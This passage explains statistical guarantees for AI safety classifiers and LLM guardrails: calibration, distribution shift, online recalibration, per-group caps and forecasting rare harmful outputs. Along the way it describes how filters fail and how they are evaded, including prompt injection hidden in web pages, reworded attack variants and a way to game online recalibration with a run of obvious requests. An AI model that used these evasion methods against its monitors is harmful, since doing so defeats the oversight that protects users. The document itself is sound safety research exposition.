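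A developer who sets a threshold once and keeps it for months depends on a single sample, so the high-confidence guarantee is the better choice for severe harms. The guarantee that holds on average suits a service that draws a new sample every week and can tolerate a bad one.

Neither method limits the other error rate. If a classifier's scores had nothing to do with danger, a developer could still cap its misses at 1% by flagging 99% of all requests.

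### When future requests differ from the sample

The fourth step of the proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the requests is equally likely. The next dangerous request therefore differs from those in the sample only in having arrived later. Tong and colleagues need the slightly stronger condition that the requests are independent draws from the same source. Four common events break both conditions.

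The first is a model update. A retrained classifier gives different scores, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold. A new version of the guarded model can have the same effect if the classifier also reads replies. The developer then has to score the sample again, and needs a new sample if any of the old one was used in training.

New topics also change the scores. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested guardrails that judge AI agents' replies by how closely the text resembles known cases. The researchers set thresholds that flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. With new request templates and document formats, the same thresholds flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (36%). Zero flags in 192 replies puts the original rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence, so chance can't explain the increase.

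A cap on false positives that holds on one chat dataset can fail on another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless messages in WildChat flagged 2.0–3.6% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection. When the researchers raised the thresholds to return to 1%, one monitor let through 328 of 344 test requests, up from 259.

If the 299 dangerous examples are synthetic, written by testers or a model, the guarantee covers only requests like them. Paraphrases also aren't independent examples. If the 299 are all variations on 30 attacks, they may count as only 30 independent examples, which would raise the 95% bound from 1% to 9.5%.

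The last is deliberate adaptation, in which people change what they send in response to the threshold. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) develops guarantees for classifiers whose use changes the population they judge. To apply these guarantees to attackers, a developer would have to know how strongly attackers respond to each threshold, and that response depends on techniques the attackers may not have invented yet.

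If the requests change, a cap of α on the error rate rises to at most α + ε. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which caps false alarms in phishing filters, gives this standard result. Here ε is the total variation distance between the old and new requests, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of requests. If 10% of dangerous requests start using a disguise that the sample doesn't contain, a 1% cap becomes 11%. The formula is of little practical use against attackers, because a developer can't measure how common a disguise is if the classifier misses it.

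### Reweighting and recalibrating

If only the mix of known attacks changes, the developer can reweight the sample to match. Suppose the sample contains 270 plainly worded dangerous requests and 30 disguised ones, but half of the dangerous requests in live traffic are now disguised. Each disguised example gets a weight of 5 (50% divided by 10%), and each plain one gets 0.56. The weighted sample has the right mix, but it is only about as informative as 108 equally weighted examples, which is too few to support a 1% cap on the error rate at 95% confidence. Reweighting also can't account for a disguise that is missing from the sample, because there are no examples of it to weight. To calculate the weights, the developer must also know the live mix, including the requests that the classifier misses.

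Online recalibration doesn't require the developer to know how requests have changed. *Performative Risk Control* credits Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès with a 2021 method that keeps adjusting a single parameter. In a simple version for missed requests, the service raises the threshold by γα after each dangerous request it catches and lowers it by γ(1 − α) after each one it misses, where γ sets the step size.

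After *T* dangerous requests and *M* misses, the threshold has moved by γ(α*T* − *M*) in total. If scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold can't go far outside that range. Below 0 the classifier misses nothing, so the threshold rises, and above 1 it misses everything, so the threshold falls. The total movement is therefore at most 1 + γ, and

|*M*/*T* − α| ≤ (1 + γ)/(γ*T*).

With α = 1% and γ = 0.05, the miss rate over the first 2,100 dangerous requests can't exceed 2%. Reaching 2,100 would take three weeks in the running example, which has 100 dangerous requests a day.

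This result needs no assumption about where the requests come from, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a related method for that reason. But the result covers only the long-run average. An attacker could send 200 obvious requests, which the service would catch, raising its threshold by 0.1, and then send the one they want it to miss. The service would have missed one request in 201, which is within its 1% cap.

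A bigger difficulty is that the service has to learn each request's true label afterwards. If it reviews only flagged requests, it records every catch but no misses, so it keeps raising the threshold and misses more and more. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), existing methods for data that changes over time typically assume that the true label is available at every step.

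Researchers have relaxed this assumption in two ways. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study a system that learns the true answer only when it is among the answers the system proposed, much as a service learns the truth only about requests it flags. Their method assumes that the data source doesn't change. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a system that learns the true answer only by querying for it, whatever it predicts. The system's total shortfall against the best fixed threshold grows roughly as *T*^(2/3), so halving the average shortfall takes about eight times as many requests.

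Queries are feasible when labels are easy to obtain and both kinds of request are common. In the running example, a reviewer would have to label about 2 million random requests to find one dangerous request that the classifier missed. Online recalibration is therefore practical for controlling false positives but can do little about rare misses.

Even with enough labels, restoring a guarantee may make a filter too strict to use. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested filters for AI agents, which act by filling in fields such as the recipient of an email or the account for a payment. Text hidden in a web page can change these fields against the user's wishes. When attackers' exact wording no longer appeared in the text, a filter with a frozen threshold let through bad values in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case, against a cap of 2%. Recalibrating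 a separate threshold for these fields lowered the rate to 0.04%, but the filter then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

### Why an overall cap can fail for a group

If a group makes up a share *p* of the dangerous requests, capping the overall miss rate at α guarantees only that the group's miss rate is at most α/*p*. For example, a classifier that misses 1% of all dangerous requests could miss 20% of those in a language that accounts for 5% of the total.

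Rahman and colleagues found large gaps of this kind. On one benchmark, a filter with a 10% cap on all fields let through only 2.9% overall, but that 2.9% included every attacked target field, such as a payment account. The average was low because it also counted the many harmless fields.

They solve this by giving each type of field its own threshold, which requires enough examples of every type. For passwords and other credentials, they had about 91 examples across six models, enough to support a cap of only about 3% at 95% confidence. A 1% cap would need roughly 300. A developer who wanted a 1% cap in each of ten languages would need 299 dangerous examples per language, or 528 per language for all ten caps to hold at once with 95% confidence.

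The meaning of an error rate also depends on its denominator. Rahman and colleagues' main measure divides the number of bad values that get through by the total number of fields, including those nobody attacked. This made little difference in their benchmarks, where attackers targeted 85–94% of the relevant fields. But on a service where one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a guarantee that less than 1% of all answers are dangerous would hold even without a classifier. The researchers therefore also describe a version that counts only attacked fields.

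Measures of accuracy can hide the same gap. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined Prompt-Guard-2, which looks for instructions hidden in text. On one test, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.062 across all inputs, low enough to pass a standard audit. For attacks alone, the average difference was 0.907, which means the detector rated most of them as almost certainly harmless.

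### Guarantees for language-model filters

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to the filters around language models. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads a model's output as it appears and raises an alarm when a safety score drops below a threshold. They set the threshold once to cap the average error rate and once to cap the error rate with high confidence. Capping the average caught more wrong answers to maths problems because it allowed a less cautious threshold.

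When monitoring for harmful conversations, Schirmer and colleagues capped the rate of false alarms, and the cap held on both datasets. On one dataset, the monitor used a classifier trained for that task and caught nearly all the harmful outputs. On the other, which contained red-teaming conversations, it used scores from Llama Guard and caught less than 80%. The guarantee was valid for both monitors, but it did not limit how many harmful conversations they missed. The researchers also capped missed detections, but reported those results only for maths problems, where a low cap on missed detections caused many false alarms.

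In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) capped missed attacks directly. Their filter is a general language model with written instructions to answer either "block" or "allow". It gives no score, so there is no threshold to adjust, and they changed the instructions instead.

Their simpler method generates 20 versions of the instructions, tests each on the same labelled attacks and calculates an upper bound on its miss rate. Of the versions whose bound is below the cap, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless inputs. Testing 20 versions makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so each has to pass at a twentieth of the usual δ. The other method uses earlier results to rewrite the instructions, and limits how much information from the test attacks it can use so that the proof still holds.

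They tested both methods on two datasets of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The caps were 10%, 20% and 30% at 90% confidence. The simpler method found no acceptable instructions in four of 12 settings, while the rewriting method succeeded in all 12. These are the rewriting method's results with GPT-5.4 mini on the larger dataset, for which the researchers had 903 attacks to set the guarantee:

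| Cap on missed attacks | Attacks missed in the final test | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% |

Error rates stayed within the caps in every setting where a method found acceptable instructions. The researchers repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of the larger dataset with another model, GPT-4o mini. With a 20% cap, the method selected no instructions on one split and stayed below the cap on the other 49, missing 9% of attacks on average. This is good evidence that the mathematical guarantee holds when the test data come from the same source as the sample.

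The caps are much too loose for severe harms. In the running example, a 10% cap allows ten missed dangerous requests a day, and blocking 22% of harmless requests would stop about 2.2 million. The smaller dataset had only 149 attacks to set the guarantee. Even if one of the 20 versions had caught them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been about 3.5%.

The guarantee also covers only one attempt per attack. Jawad and colleagues separately tested 30 attacks with up to 100 reworded variants of each, counting an attack as successful if any variant got through. Instructions chosen under the 10% cap let through at most 7% of the attacks, while those from two ordinary optimisation methods let through up to 80%. But 7% of 30 is only two attacks, so the true rate could still be around 20%. A human attacker could also invent a disguise that isn't among the variants tested.

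None of these filters comes with a guarantee for the dangerous requests that worry developers most. A developer with red-teaming data could calculate one. Anthropic's researchers had about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming for their weapons classifiers, more than 20 times the 299 needed. But many of those exchanges probably came from the same people trying variations on the same idea, and the guarantee would cover only new attempts of that kind, not attacks that use a new method. It would still be a useful check on each new version of a classifier.

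### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

When the classifier misses a request, the model may still refuse it, but this safeguard fails at random. A model asked the same question 10,000 times may refuse 9,999 times and answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such small probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

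The researchers first estimate each query's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful output. They then look at how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, −log(−log *p*) for the worst query should in many cases rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

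Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the worst of 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −log *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a drop of a quarter, and the line predicts another drop of a quarter for each further tenfold increase:

| Queries | −log *p* for the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
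| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

A test of 1,000 queries might produce no harmful answers, but a set of 100,000 would probably include a query that gets a harmful answer about once every 50 times it is sent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safe to release.

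This accuracy is impressive for events that never appeared in the test, but the forecast is too low one time in three, so it is not an upper bound. Most of the results concern the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is easy to calculate. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the method was right in 75% of cases when predicting whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

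The researchers' longest forecasts extrapolated from 100 queries to 500,000, a factor of 5,000. A service with 10 million requests a day handles 3.65 billion a year, so forecasting a year from 1,000 test queries would mean extrapolating by a factor of 3.65 million. The researchers also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that users don't adapt. This is the same exchangeability assumption as before, and attackers violate it in the same way.

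Newer methods estimate even smaller probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes an unsafe version of the model, samples harmful answers from it and reweights them to match the original. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but use more of their computation on partial answers that seem to be leading to harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and proposes a score for such estimates that penalises both false alarms and false reassurance. These methods can estimate how often a model fails on a given set of prompts, but they can't predict which prompts attackers will choose.

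Jones and colleagues suggest also running the forecasts after release. A service could track the highest elicitation probabilities in its recent traffic and estimate how much longer it can operate at low risk. Because the data would be current, the forecasts would adjust as usage changed, but they would account for a new kind of attack only after someone had tried it.
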